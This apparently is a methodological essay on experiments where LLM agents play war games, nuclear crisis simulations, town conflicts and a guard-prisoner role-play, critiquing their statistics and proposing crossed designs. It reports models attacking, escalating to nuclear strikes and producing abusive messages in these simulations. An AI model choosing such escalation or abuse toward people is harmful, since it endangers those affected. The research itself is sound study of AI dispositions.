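| All models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 | 72.2 |

Both the model and the situation affected whether war broke out. The same baseline prompt led to war in 19 of GPT-5's 20 games and in none of Sonnet's, so the situation alone cannot explain GPT-5's attacks. But every Sonnet game had a war when the agents knew that there were exactly ten periods. The program's limit was ten periods in every condition, so only the agents' knowledge had changed. Any disposition Sonnet has to hold back therefore depends on not knowing when the game will end.

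### When every game ends in war

With a known end, all four models reached a 100% war rate, so they can't be ranked by war rate in that condition. This *ceiling effect* hid the differences between the models, which makes the known end a strong situation by this measure.

A ceiling also distorts comparisons of how much each model changed. Chupilkin reports that the third agent had its largest effect on Sonnet, whose war rate rose by 30 points, while GPT-5's rose by only 5. But GPT-5's rate started at 95%, so 5 points was the most it could rise. Sonnet's rate rose by 30 of a possible 100 points, while GPT-5 Mini's rose by 20 of a possible 25. Messages made no difference to Sonnet's war rate because it was already at the floor of zero.

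The models are easiest to tell apart in the condition with messages, where their war rates range from 0% to 90%. GPT-5 fought in 18 of 20 games there and Gemini in 10 (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.01). At baseline, they fought in 19 and 18 games, which is no evidence of a difference. An experimenter who wants to compare models should therefore choose a situation with moderate attack rates rather than the most violent one.

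When the war rate is at its ceiling, the timing of wars can sometimes still reveal differences between models. With a known end, 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period, and the other 20 games stayed peaceful for 6.8 periods on average. Chupilkin does not say which models played those 20 games, but each model played exactly 20. With three agents, six wars began after the first period, and Sonnet had exactly six wars. These totals would fit if Sonnet never attacked in the first period and accounted for every delayed war in both conditions. This is only a guess, since other models did occasionally delay (one war at baseline and one with messages began in the second period). If it is right, the models still behaved very differently with a known end.

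### War rates and attack rates

A war needs only one attacker, so the war rate is higher than the share of agents that attack. Chupilkin also reports how many agents attacked in each war, which is enough to calculate that share:

| Condition | Games ending in war | Agents that attacked | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 of 80 | 79 of 160 | 49.4% |
| Three agents | 65 of 80 | 149 of 240 | 62.1% |
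| Known end | 80 of 80 | 132 of 160 | 82.5% |
| Messages | 34 of 80 | 41 of 160 | 25.6% |

The distinction matters most when the number of agents changes. If each of *n* agents attacks with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

chance of war = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 50%, two agents go to war in 75% of games and three agents in 87.5%. Adding the third agent raises the war rate even though no agent has become more aggressive.

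The *q* that would produce each model's baseline war rate is exactly 50% for GPT-5 Mini, about 78% for GPT-5, about 68% for Gemini and zero for Sonnet. From these values we would expect 78 attackers at baseline, and there were 79, so the assumption of independence seems reasonable. With a third agent and no change in behaviour, the four models would average a war rate of about 71%, but the observed rate was 81.3%. So roughly 6 points of the 16-point rise come from having another agent who might attack, and about 10 come from agents attacking more often.

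The share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49.4% to 62.1%, which supports this. Sonnet is the clearest case, because it fought in six of 20 games, and adding more agents that never attack could not have produced a war. One of its explanations suggests a reason unrelated to the number of rivals. In period 10, Sonnet called that round a "natural focal point" for defecting at the end of the game, although nobody had told it that the game would last ten periods. It may have guessed the length by assuming that experimenters prefer round numbers.

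### Copies as co-players

Chupilkin's agents apparently always played copies of themselves, so changing the model being studied also changed the other player. In a longer game, this would make it hard to tell whether a model was starting fights or retaliating.

The rules of this game remove most of that ambiguity. The first attack ends the game, so no attack can be retaliation. At baseline, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before either agent had seen the other do anything. Agents attacked in 77 or 78 of their 160 first-period choices (about 48%) and in one or two of their 506 later choices. A first-period attack may still depend on what the focal agent expects from its partner, but the prompt doesn't identify the partner, so that expectation comes from the focal agent itself.

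The timing of the wars also casts doubt on Chupilkin's conclusion that messages reduce conflict by allowing agents to signal and reciprocate. A message becomes visible only in the following period, but 33 of the 34 wars in the message condition began in the first. There were 18 fewer first-period wars than at baseline, which accounts for the whole drop from 65% to 42.5%. If the program worked as Chupilkin describes, agents became more peaceful before they had read any messages. They may have expected messages to help later, or the mention of a public channel may have made the game seem more cooperative. An experimenter could check this by telling agents about the channel but never delivering their messages.

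### How the models read the payoffs

The prompt ranks the outcomes of each period but doesn't specify whether an agent's payoffs add up across periods. This ambiguity could explain much of the gap between the models.

Suppose the payoffs do add up, with *T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, and that a peaceful partner holds back until the final period, when both agents attack. An agent that attacks in the first of ten periods gets 4 points if its partner holds back and 1 point if its partner attacks too. An agent that holds back gets 28 points if its partner is peaceful (nine periods at 3 points and one at 1) and 0 if its partner attacks in the first period. Holding back is therefore better if the partner is more than 4% likely to do the same. An attack ends the game, so the attacker loses all the later periods of peace. This removes greed as a motive in the early periods and leaves only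 fear, as in the Stag Hunt.

If only the final outcome counts, the game is much closer to a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which attacking is better whatever the partner does. Sonnet cited "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" to justify its restraint, which fits payoffs that add up across rounds. An agent running GPT-5 wrote that attacking "strictly dominates" doing nothing, which fits a single payoff. The two models might have the same attitude to their partners but different interpretations of the rules. A comprehension question about how payoffs accumulate would have helped to settle this.

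The same calculation weakens the case for attacking when the final period is known. Gemini reasoned backwards from the tenth period, where attacking is clearly better, and concluded that it should attack from the start. That argument works in an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection does not end the game. With payoffs that add up as above, two well-informed agents could both hold back until the final period, and neither would gain by attacking earlier. The models may have been repeating a famous argument that does not quite apply here. By Chupilkin's coding, 27.3% of the private explanations in this condition contained this argument, compared with 1.2% at baseline. The prompt also asks for the action before the explanation, so some of these explanations may justify a choice the model had already written down.

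### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's experiment uses a much richer conflict, in which two models lead rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models announce an intention and choose an action at the same time. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The program assigns them values from −95 to 1000, which the models do not see. The side that chooses the more escalatory action gains territory, and a big enough lead wins the game.

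GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The results had not been peer reviewed when Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* covered them.

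Payne recorded the highest level each model reached in each game. For GPT-5.2, the median of these peaks was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in those with deadlines. Claude's was about 850 in both. A value of 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, 850 means threatening major cities, and 950 means a final warning before a strategic strike. A higher value is not always more violent, since 725 stands for several actual nuclear strikes. Payne calls Claude a calculating hawk, GPT-5.2 a Jekyll and Hyde, and Gemini a madman, but stresses that these "personalities" depend on context.

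Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game. At most, losing models reduced their violence. This suggests a shared cause more than a model's personality. The game's rules may be that cause, since they gave territory to whoever escalated further, so conceding would have helped the other side win. Another possible explanation is that all three models learned from similar writing about nuclear strategy.

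### Deadlines or scenarios

The change in GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few games. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 reached 450, the level of a limited nuclear strike, in one of four open-ended games and in all eight games with deadlines (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02).

But the cause may not be the deadlines. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the effect of time cannot be fully separated from the effect of the story. These were GPT-5.2's peaks:

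| Scenario | Deadline | GPT-5.2's peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance under test | None | 125–250 |
| Rising and declining powers | None | 175–450 |
| Race for minerals | 15 turns | 450 and 725 |
| Military standoff | 12 turns | 850 and 950 |
| Survival of the regime | 20 turns | 725 and 1000 |
| Fear of a first strike | 15 turns | 950 and 1000 |

The stories with deadlines were also more alarming. In the first-strike scenario, models read that the side that strikes first will probably survive and the side that hesitates faces annihilation. In the regime scenario, they read that "all options must be considered". The race for minerals comes closest to testing the deadline alone, because losing it means economic decline rather than destruction. GPT-5.2's peaks there were higher than in almost all its open-ended games but lower than in most of its other games with deadlines. This suggests that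 the deadline and the threat of destruction both mattered, although the evidence comes from only two games.

Payne argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadlines the likely cause. Running the same story with and without its deadline would be a better test. Even the open-ended games had a known limit of 40 turns, so Payne compared a near deadline with a distant one. Chupilkin's experiment instead varied whether agents knew when the end would come.

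GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents when games had deadlines. In open-ended games, it played Claude three times, Gemini once and itself once. In games with deadlines, it played Claude three times and Gemini five times. Some of its escalation might therefore be a response to Gemini. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2's results against Claude also reversed, from three losses without deadlines to three wins with them.

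### Accidents

In Payne's simulation, any action at 125 or above had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of being replaced by one that was one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 reached 1000, strategic nuclear war, in two games, both times by accident after choosing 950 in one and 725 in the other. Claude never reached 1000, and Gemini made the only deliberate choice of it.

Peaks are especially sensitive to accidents, because a single accident can set the peak for a whole game. If ten actions in a game each have a 10% chance of going wrong, there is a 65% chance of at least one accident. The chance of an accident also depended on the model's own estimate of the risk of miscalculation. A model that rated the risk as high had accidents three times as often as one that rated it as low, so a higher rating could make a model look more aggressive.

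Accidents make only a modest difference to the main finding. If we replace the two accidental values of 1000 with the actions GPT-5.2 chose, its median peak in games with deadlines falls from 900 to about 788, which is still far above 175.

### Who played which leader

Each player also received a leader to play. President Alpha is cautious, intellectual and deliberative, with a moderate tolerance for risk. Premier Beta is unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. Alpha was the aggressor in every game. If one model played Beta more often than the others, part of that model's "personality" would come from its instructions.

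Payne says that every model played both leaders in several games and that the differences between models persisted whichever side they played. But the paper does not report how many times each model played each leader, or compare a model's behaviour in the two roles. Each model also played unequal numbers of games with and without deadlines. If a model's game against itself counts as two, Claude played eight open-ended games and six with deadlines, GPT-5.2 played six and eight, and Gemini played four and ten. Payne has put the full results online, so other researchers could count the roles and redo the comparison.

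The published quotations suggest that the roles mattered. Gemini described its own style as "intuitive with bravado", which is the wording of Beta's profile. Claude also wrote about its unpredictable reputation when it played Beta. GPT-5.2 described Gemini as prone to dramatic gestures, with a "dangerously high risk tolerance". This closely follows the intelligence briefing that Alpha receives about Beta, although Payne says that the models' judgements of one another emerged organically.

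Other evidence points to the model. When Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, it called the enemy State Beta in its explanation, so it must have been playing the cautious President Alpha. The leader's profile does not explain that choice well, but the first-strike scenario does.

Comparisons between pairs of models have similar problems. Claude's game against itself ended after seven turns, Gemini's after nine, and GPT-5.2's ran for the full 40, but each game used a different scenario. The alliance scenario allows a fairer comparison. In that scenario, GPT-5.2 and its copy never went above level 125 in 40 turns, while the highest level in its game against Claude was 575. GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in this scenario, so Claude must have reached 575. GPT-5.2 therefore stayed fairly restrained even against an opponent that used nuclear weapons. This is some of the paper's best evidence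 for a disposition, but it comes from one game per pair.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. On this view, training gives the model a high threshold for escalation that enough pressure can overcome. Payne accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, and that a different underlying model could explain the pattern. Researchers cannot determine which explanation is right by comparing three companies' products.

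### Whether a trait carries over

If "hawk" or "pacifist" described a model in general, the model should rank similarly in different conflicts, but Chupilkin's and Payne's rankings are hard to reconcile. Sonnet was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's game, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 threatened or used nuclear weapons at 450 or above in 86% of its games in Payne's simulation, more than either rival. GPT-5 was the most warlike model in Chupilkin's game, but GPT-5.2 was the most restrained in Payne's open-ended games. A known end greatly changed Sonnet's behavior in Chupilkin's game, while deadlines left Claude's median peak almost unchanged in Payne's.

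The model versions may have differed, so this does not prove that one model behaved in opposite ways. The choices also differed, since an agent in Chupilkin's game can only keep the peace or end the game, while one in Payne's can escalate gradually and gain territory by doing so. Still, the results of either experiment would have been a poor basis for predicting the other's.

In King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, Payne sees a parallel with the earlier tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where GPT was also hopeful, Claude flexible and Gemini ruthless. These labels are loose enough to fit many results. GPT-5 went to war in 95% of Chupilkin's baseline games, which is hard to reconcile with a hopeful GPT.

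Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*. Ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, played one another in five games. Each pair played 300 separate single-round matches of each game. Every model met nearly the same set of opponents, which largely solves the problem of copies. Because each match had only one round, models also could not retaliate.

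The researchers gave each model seven disposition scores based on four of the games. Besides Chicken and the Stag Hunt, these were the Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and high output lowers the price for both, and the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. They then looked for the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. The weights were:

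| Game | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | How often the model dares instead of swerving | +0.35 |
| Cournot duopoly | How close output is to the level that is best for both | −0.45 |
| Cournot duopoly | Own output minus the rival's | +0.49 |
| Stag Hunt | How often the model chooses the cooperative option | −0.38 |
| Stag Hunt | How often both players choose it | −0.34 |
| Vickrey auction | Size of the bid | +0.38 |
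| Vickrey auction | How close the bid is to the item's true value | +0.19 |

Mammadli and colleagues interpret this component as competitiveness. Models that dared more in Chicken tended to produce more than their rivals in the duopoly and to avoid the cooperative option in the Stag Hunt. Greed is the only reason to attack in Chicken and fear is the only reason in the Stag Hunt, so competitiveness would combine the two.

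However, the evidence for such a trait is weak. The component accounts for 43% of the differences between models, but with only ten models and seven scores, a standard approximation suggests that unrelated scores would produce a first component of around 40% by chance. Some of the scores are also related by definition. Both duopoly scores depend on the model's own output, and both players in the Stag Hunt can choose the cooperative option only if the model does. Two of the scores also depend partly on the opponent's move.

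Models from one family can also differ sharply. In Chicken, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. A model's developer is therefore a poor guide to its behavior, and so is its size, since both the smaller and the larger version never dared. In the duopoly, models from the same family behaved more alike. The Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively, while most Granite and Mistral models cooperated.

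The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the game. Mammadli and colleagues examined how many matches it took to rank pairs of models correctly by points earned. In the duopoly, 20 matches per pairing gave the same order as the full 300 for 95% of pairs. Colonel Blotto, in which players divide a budget between several battlefields, needed 200, because nearly all the models spread their budget evenly and earned similar scores. These numbers don't transfer directly to attack rates, but small samples can be misleading there too. In Chupilkin's baseline, GPT-5 fought in 19 of 20 games and GPT-5 Mini in 15, a difference that is not statistically significant (p is about 0.18 by Fisher's exact test). Differences as large as the one between the Granite models are much easier to detect. If one model dared in all of its first four games of Chicken and another in none, the p-value would be about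 0.03.

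## Crossing several manipulations in one experiment

Experiments that change one thing at a time can miss causes that work together. Suppose a model attacks often when food is scarce and its partner is hostile, but rarely otherwise. These invented figures are its attack rates:

| | Peaceful partner | Hostile partner |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 5% | 5% |
| Scarce food | 5% | 60% |

An experimenter who starts with plentiful food and a peaceful partner, then changes only the food or only the partner, will miss any effect that requires both changes. A *crossed* design can reveal such effects because it combines every level of each factor with every level of the others.

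### A design with 24 cells

Suppose three language models each control a delivery robot that shares a charger with another robot. On each turn, a robot can charge, wait or ram the other, which keeps its rival off the charger for three turns. The experimenter varies three features of the situation:

- **Scarcity:** the charger supplies a little energy per turn or plenty.
- **Partner:** one script never rams. The other rams on fixed turns, starting with the second, whatever the focal robot does.
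- **Payoff:** the focal robot keeps any extra energy it gains by ramming, or it forfeits that energy and loses a further point.

Crossing three models with two levels of scarcity, two partners and two payoff schemes gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 cells. Each run starts afresh and ends once the focal robot has had ten opportunities to ram. The outcome is whether the focal robot rammed at least once.

Scarcity usually makes attacks more profitable, so a response to scarcity is hard to distinguish from a response to payoffs. Crossing the manipulations helps separate the two. With the peaceful partner and the second payoff scheme, ramming always loses points and there is nothing to retaliate against. If a model still rams more often when energy is scarce, neither profit nor retaliation explains the increase.

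The experimenter should write down what each account predicts before running anything:

| Account | Comparing models in one situation | Comparing situations for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Purely dispositional | Rates differ, by the same amount in all eight situations | Rates do not change |
| Purely situational | Rates are the same | Rates change, in the same way for all three models |
| Mixed, without interaction | Rates differ by the same amount in all eight situations | Rates change by the same amount for all three models |
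| Mixed, with interaction | The gap between models depends on the situation | The effect of the situation depends on the model |

The rates in 24 cells can vary around their average in 23 independent ways. Two of these are overall differences between the three models, seven are overall differences between the eight situations, and the other 14 are interactions between model and situation. If the experimenter tests all 14 interactions separately at the usual 5% level and none exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. It is therefore best to choose in advance one or two interactions to test.

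The first two accounts predict that certain differences are zero, and a small experiment that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that they are zero. The experimenter should decide how small a difference must be to count as zero, and check for ceiling effects.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the true attack rates in two groups are 50% and 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test, each group needs

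*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 93 independent runs.

Here 0.6 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% test and 80% power. A crossed design is efficient because every run counts towards every comparison. With eight runs per cell, 192 in total, the scarcity and partner comparisons each have 96 runs per side. Comparing two of the models takes 12 runs per cell to get 96 runs for each, because each model appears in only eight cells.

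In a balanced 2×2 design, detecting a 20-point interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a 20-point main effect. Let *v* be the variance of the measured rate in each cell. A main effect is the average of two cells minus the average of the other two, so its variance is 4 × *v*/4 = *v*. An interaction is a difference between differences, which adds and subtracts the four rates without averaging them, so its variance is 4*v*. In the robot experiment, testing whether scarcity affects model A 20 points more than model B takes about 47 runs per cell, or 1,128 in total.

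Many published experiments are much smaller. With 20 games per cell, as in Chupilkin's war game, a difference between differences has a standard error of about 22 percentage points when attack rates are near 50%. An experiment of this size would reliably detect only interactions of around 63 points or more.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

An interaction can be present in percentage points and absent in *log-odds*, the scale that many statistical models use for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of an attack are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the logarithm of that number. These invented rates give an example:

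| | Plentiful | Scarce | Change in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 80% | +40 | 0.67 to 4, or six times |
| Model B | 4% | 20% | +16 | 0.04 to 0.25, or six times |

In percentage points, scarcity affects A 24 points more than B. In log-odds, it adds log 6 to both, so there is no interaction. The percentage-point scale is better for predicting how many extra attacks scarcity will cause. Log-odds are better if we think scarcity gives every model the same push from a different starting point. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results. No change of scale can remove an interaction in which scarcity makes one model more aggressive and another less so.

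### Material and symbolic threats

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, found an interaction between realistic threats, which are to a group's safety and resources, and symbolic threats, which are to its values and traditions. They put 25 language-model agents with different personas in a simulated town for three days and divided them into two arbitrary groups. For each kind of threat, agents repeatedly read statements that either asserted or denied that the other group posed it. The researchers ran each of the four combinations ten times.

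They modelled the hourly rate of hostile actions on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient was 0.33 for realistic threat, 0.16 for symbolic threat and −0.15 for the interaction. If the model codes each threat as 0 or 1, these figures imply the following rates relative to a town with neither threat:

| | No realistic threat | Realistic threat |
|---|---|---|
| No symbolic threat | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| Symbolic threat | 1.17 | 1.40 |

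Symbolic threat raised hostility by 17% on its own but hardly at all when agents already felt a realistic threat. The combined effect is smaller than expected whether the separate effects are multiplied (1.63 times baseline hostility) or added (1.56 times).

A second set of 160 runs crossed both threats with segregated or mixed housing and with equal or unequal group sizes, again with ten runs per combination. The interaction between the threats was weaker but still negative (−0.09, p = 0.041). Segregation reduced hostility overall, perhaps because agents had fewer chances to be hostile. About 50% of interactions between agents crossed group lines in the first set and 23% in the second. The researchers measured hostile actions as a share of all actions, which does not adjust for this difference in contact between groups.

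This study crossed all its factors but did not vary the agent's disposition. Every agent used Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Abdurahman and colleagues chose it because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 refused to act with hostility or showed none in preliminary tests. The choice of model therefore made a large difference to hostility, and the results show how threats combine in one permissive model.

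The threats were also unusual situational pressures, because the town had no real shortage or danger. Agents instead read statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", which describe the agent's feelings as well as its situation. An agent that then acts with hostility may just be playing the role it was given. Because agents in the comparison condition read statements denying the threats, we don't know how agents would behave with no statements at all.

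The main analysis used 37,105 hourly records of individual agents, but the experimenters assigned threats to only 40 towns, so treating the records as independent would greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence. The methods section describes a statistical model with a separate baseline for each agent and each town, which would address this problem, but the report of the main result mentions only the agent baselines.

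### Identical clones that talk

Counting related observations as independent is called *false replication*, or pseudoreplication. If one agent attacks and seven others join the feud, the experimenter has seen one outbreak rather than eight independent decisions to fight.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of one model remain comparable after they talk. Each run had eight copies of a Qwen3 model with the same instructions and settings. In the main condition, four copies received one private document about how to divide a budget and four received another. Each group of four then talked among themselves for 30 rounds. Each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after the conversation. *Drift* is the total change across the five personality traits,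 each scored from 1 to 5.

Some controls removed the conversation, the documents or both. Another control had the copies write privately for 30 rounds, with as many model calls as in the conversations. The researchers used two scenarios, a community grant and a company's budget for adopting AI. The table shows average drift, and its figures for copies without documents are derived from the published differences.

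| Condition | Runs per scenario | Community grant | Company budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Documents and private writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Documents only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Conversation only | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Among copies with documents, conversation added about 0.92 points to drift in the first scenario (p = 0.0008) and 0.91 in the second (p = 0.0039), or roughly 0.18 points per trait. Without the no-conversation controls, the researchers might have attributed all 1.68 points of drift in the first scenario to conversation, although 0.76 appeared without it. Much of the drift without conversation came from randomness in how the model answered. When the researchers removed this randomness and repeated the questionnaire, drift fell to zero without conversation and remained above 1 with it.

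The private-writing control weakens the claim in the paper's title. Writing alone produced about three-quarters of the increase, and the difference between writing and conversation was not statistically significant in either scenario (p = 0.14 and 0.39). A long history of generated text may therefore change an agent's answers even if nobody replies.

These results also show that an interaction can reverse between scenarios. In the community-grant scenario, conversation increased drift by 0.31 more without documents than with them, but in the other scenario it increased drift by 0.53 less without them. The effect of conversation varied between models too. In later tests, it added 1.65 and 1.29 to drift in the two scenarios for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but only 0.11 and 0.00 for GPT-4.1-mini.

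### What counts as one unit

Drift and dependence are different. Conversation could change every agent without making members of the same run more alike. Statisticians measure dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ, roughly the share of variation that members of a run have in common. With *m* agents per run,

effective number of agents = actual number ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The highest correlation that Zheng and colleagues found was 0.129, at which 40 agents provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. But it came from a condition without conversation, in which the agents had never met. In the two main conversation conditions, the correlations were −0.079 and 0.034. These estimates are rough because there were so few runs, but they are not evidence that conversation made agents' drift more alike. The agents' statements about the budget are better evidence of mutual influence.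 Group members' wording became more similar over the 30 rounds when they conversed, but not when they wrote privately.

For aggression, the correlation could be much higher, because an attack on one agent can provoke several others. With eight agents per run and ρ = 0.3, ten runs contain 80 agents but provide only about as much information as 26 independent ones. Since nobody knows ρ in advance, the safest approach is to summarise each run in one number, such as its overall attack rate, and compare runs. A run counts as one unit if it starts fresh and shares no messages or memory with other runs.

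Repeating a run doesn't always create a new unit. When Zheng and colleagues set the model to choose its most likely answer every time, three runs without conversation gave identical budget decisions, so the second and third added no information.

The unit also depends on the claim. A thousand runs of one trained policy estimate that policy's behavior precisely, but they are only one observation about the training method that produced it. Similarly, the robot experiment can compare its three models precisely, but it has only three observations about language models in general.

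### Sampling the wording

Experimenters who claim that scarcity makes a model aggressive usually mean that it does so under any reasonable description of the scarcity, so they also need to sample different wordings. Statisticians call wording a *random* factor in this case, because the wordings tested represent a larger set of possible wordings. The three models are a *fixed* factor if the claim is only about those models.

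Suppose the effect of scarcity varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and attack rates are near 50%. The experimenter can afford 1,000 runs with scarce energy and 1,000 with plentiful energy:

| Wordings | Runs per wording in each condition | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.2 points |
| 20 | 50 | 3.2 points |

Extra runs with a single wording hardly reduce the error, because they only measure the effect of that wording more precisely. Spreading the same number of runs across twenty wordings reduces the error by more than two-thirds.

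Every wording should appear in every cell. Otherwise, the effect of a harsher phrase that appears only in the scarce condition could be mistaken for an effect of scarcity. In the robot experiment, 12 wordings with four runs each would give 48 runs per cell, or 1,152 in total. That is just above the 1,128 runs the interaction test needs, though the test would need more if the interaction varied between wordings. The wordings must also keep the rules the same, which comprehension checks can help confirm.

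Abdurahman and colleagues wrote paraphrases of their threat statements and used them to study the model's internal activity, but the agents in the towns read standardised statements. The 40 runs therefore provide little evidence about how much the behaviour depends on wording.

### Guards and prisoners

*I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2025) crossed more factors in 2,400 conversations between a guard and a prisoner, played by Llama 3, Orca 2, Command R, Mixtral, Mistral 2 and GPT-4.1. The prisoner tried either to get an extra hour in the yard or to persuade the guard to let it escape. The researchers also varied whether the prompts warned that the conversation might become abusive and whether they included a notice about the research. With five pairs of personalities, this gives 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 240 scenarios, each run ten times. An earlier version with the same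 title (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), which used all of these models except GPT-4.1, describes the procedure.

The model, the goal, the warning and the notice were fully crossed. The personalities were not. A guard could be abusive, respectful or unspecified, and a prisoner could be rebellious, peaceful or unspecified, which allows nine pairs. The researchers ran only five:

| | Rebellious prisoner | Peaceful prisoner | Unspecified prisoner |
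|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive guard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Respectful guard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unspecified guard | No | No | Yes |

The 2024 version reports how much each personality changed the percentage of toxic messages compared with an unspecified one: +25.3 points for an abusive guard, −12.4 for a respectful guard, +10.2 for a rebellious prisoner and +2.6 for a peaceful prisoner. But because of the missing cells, either both agents had a personality or neither did. If the regression had a separate term for each personality, as the description suggests, the data can't determine these four effects, because adding 10 points to both guard effects and subtracting 10 from both prisoner effects would fit exactly as well.

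The published figures look like one arbitrary choice among these solutions. The two guard effects sum to 12.9 points and the two prisoner effects to 12.8, and some statistical software produces matching sums like these when the data cannot determine a unique solution. The suggestion that a submissive prisoner encourages abuse rests on comparing peaceful prisoners with unspecified ones, so these figures give it little support.

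Comparisons within the four completed pairs are sound. An abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by 37.7 percentage points compared with a respectful one, and a rebellious prisoner raised it by 7.6 points compared with a peaceful one. The prisoner's goal made almost no difference. These results support the main conclusion that the guard's personality mattered most, although one would expect instructions to be merciless and to humiliate the prisoner "if needed" to produce toxic messages.

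Toxic messages also appeared when neither agent had an assigned personality. Campedelli and colleagues attribute this to the roles, but every conversation had a guard and a prisoner, so the experiment had no comparison condition without a hierarchy. The guard also always spoke first and last. A version with two prisoners, or with the prisoner speaking first, would help show whether authority was responsible.

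Failed conversations are another problem. Agents sometimes swapped roles or spoke for each other, and the 2025 version analyzed only 1,600 of its 2,400 conversations. In the earlier version, 90.5% of Mistral 2's conversations failed, compared with only 1.5% of Command R's. When failure rates are uneven, excluding the failures unbalances a crossed design, and the remaining conversations may not be typical of the model.

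### When a model recognises the experiment

The research notice in the prison study partly tests whether models act out a famous experiment they recognise. It told both agents that the researchers were replicating the Stanford Prison Experiment, a 1971 study in which students playing guards abused students playing prisoners. In the 2024 results, the notice had only a minor effect on toxicity.

Recognition may still have mattered. The notice also warned that the researchers could stop the experiment if the agents behaved indecently. Naming the study might have encouraged abuse while the warning discouraged it, and the two effects cancelled out. A model could also recognise the study from the prison setting, with its guard and prisoner, without being told the name.

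Recognition had a clearer effect in Ong's flipped Prisoner's Dilemma, where both models still chose "cooperate" when the prompt named the game. A crossed design could separate the effect of the name from that of the story by presenting a familiar and an invented version of a conflict, each with and without the experiment's name. If attacks rose with the name in both versions, the name would be a likely cause. If attacks were common only in the familiar story, with or without the name, the model might be repeating material from its training data, or the invented story might differ in some other way. Using several invented stories would make the second explanation less likely.

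A third condition could give the scenario the wrong name. If calling a bargaining game a prison experiment made agents abusive, they would be responding to the label rather than the situation.

### What each design can exclude

The table below covers the designs in their usual form, with weights fixed during testing unless stated otherwise. "Yes" means a well-run experiment rules out the explanation for the difference it measures, and "measured" means the experiment deliberately varies that factor. No design excludes chance on its own, so the last column lists what the experimenter must repeat.

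| Design | Skill | Retaliation | Wording | Payoff | Training history | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity varied during training | No | No | Yes, if agents read no text | No | Measured | Training runs |
| Scarcity varied for a trained language model | Yes | With a peaceful script | If only the simulator's numbers change | No | Yes | Runs |
| Scripted co-players swapped | Yes | Measured | Yes, with identical prompts | No | Yes | Runs |
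| Cross-play between training populations | No | If only first attacks count | Yes, if agents read no text | Partly | Measured, but with its parts combined | Training runs |
| Payoffs changed | With a comprehension check | With a peaceful script | With neutral labels | Measured | Yes | Runs |
| Same conflict given to different models | No | With a peaceful script | No | Partly | No | Runs |
| 24-cell crossed design with sampled wordings | With a comprehension check | Measured | Yes | Measured | No, when comparing models | Runs and wordings |
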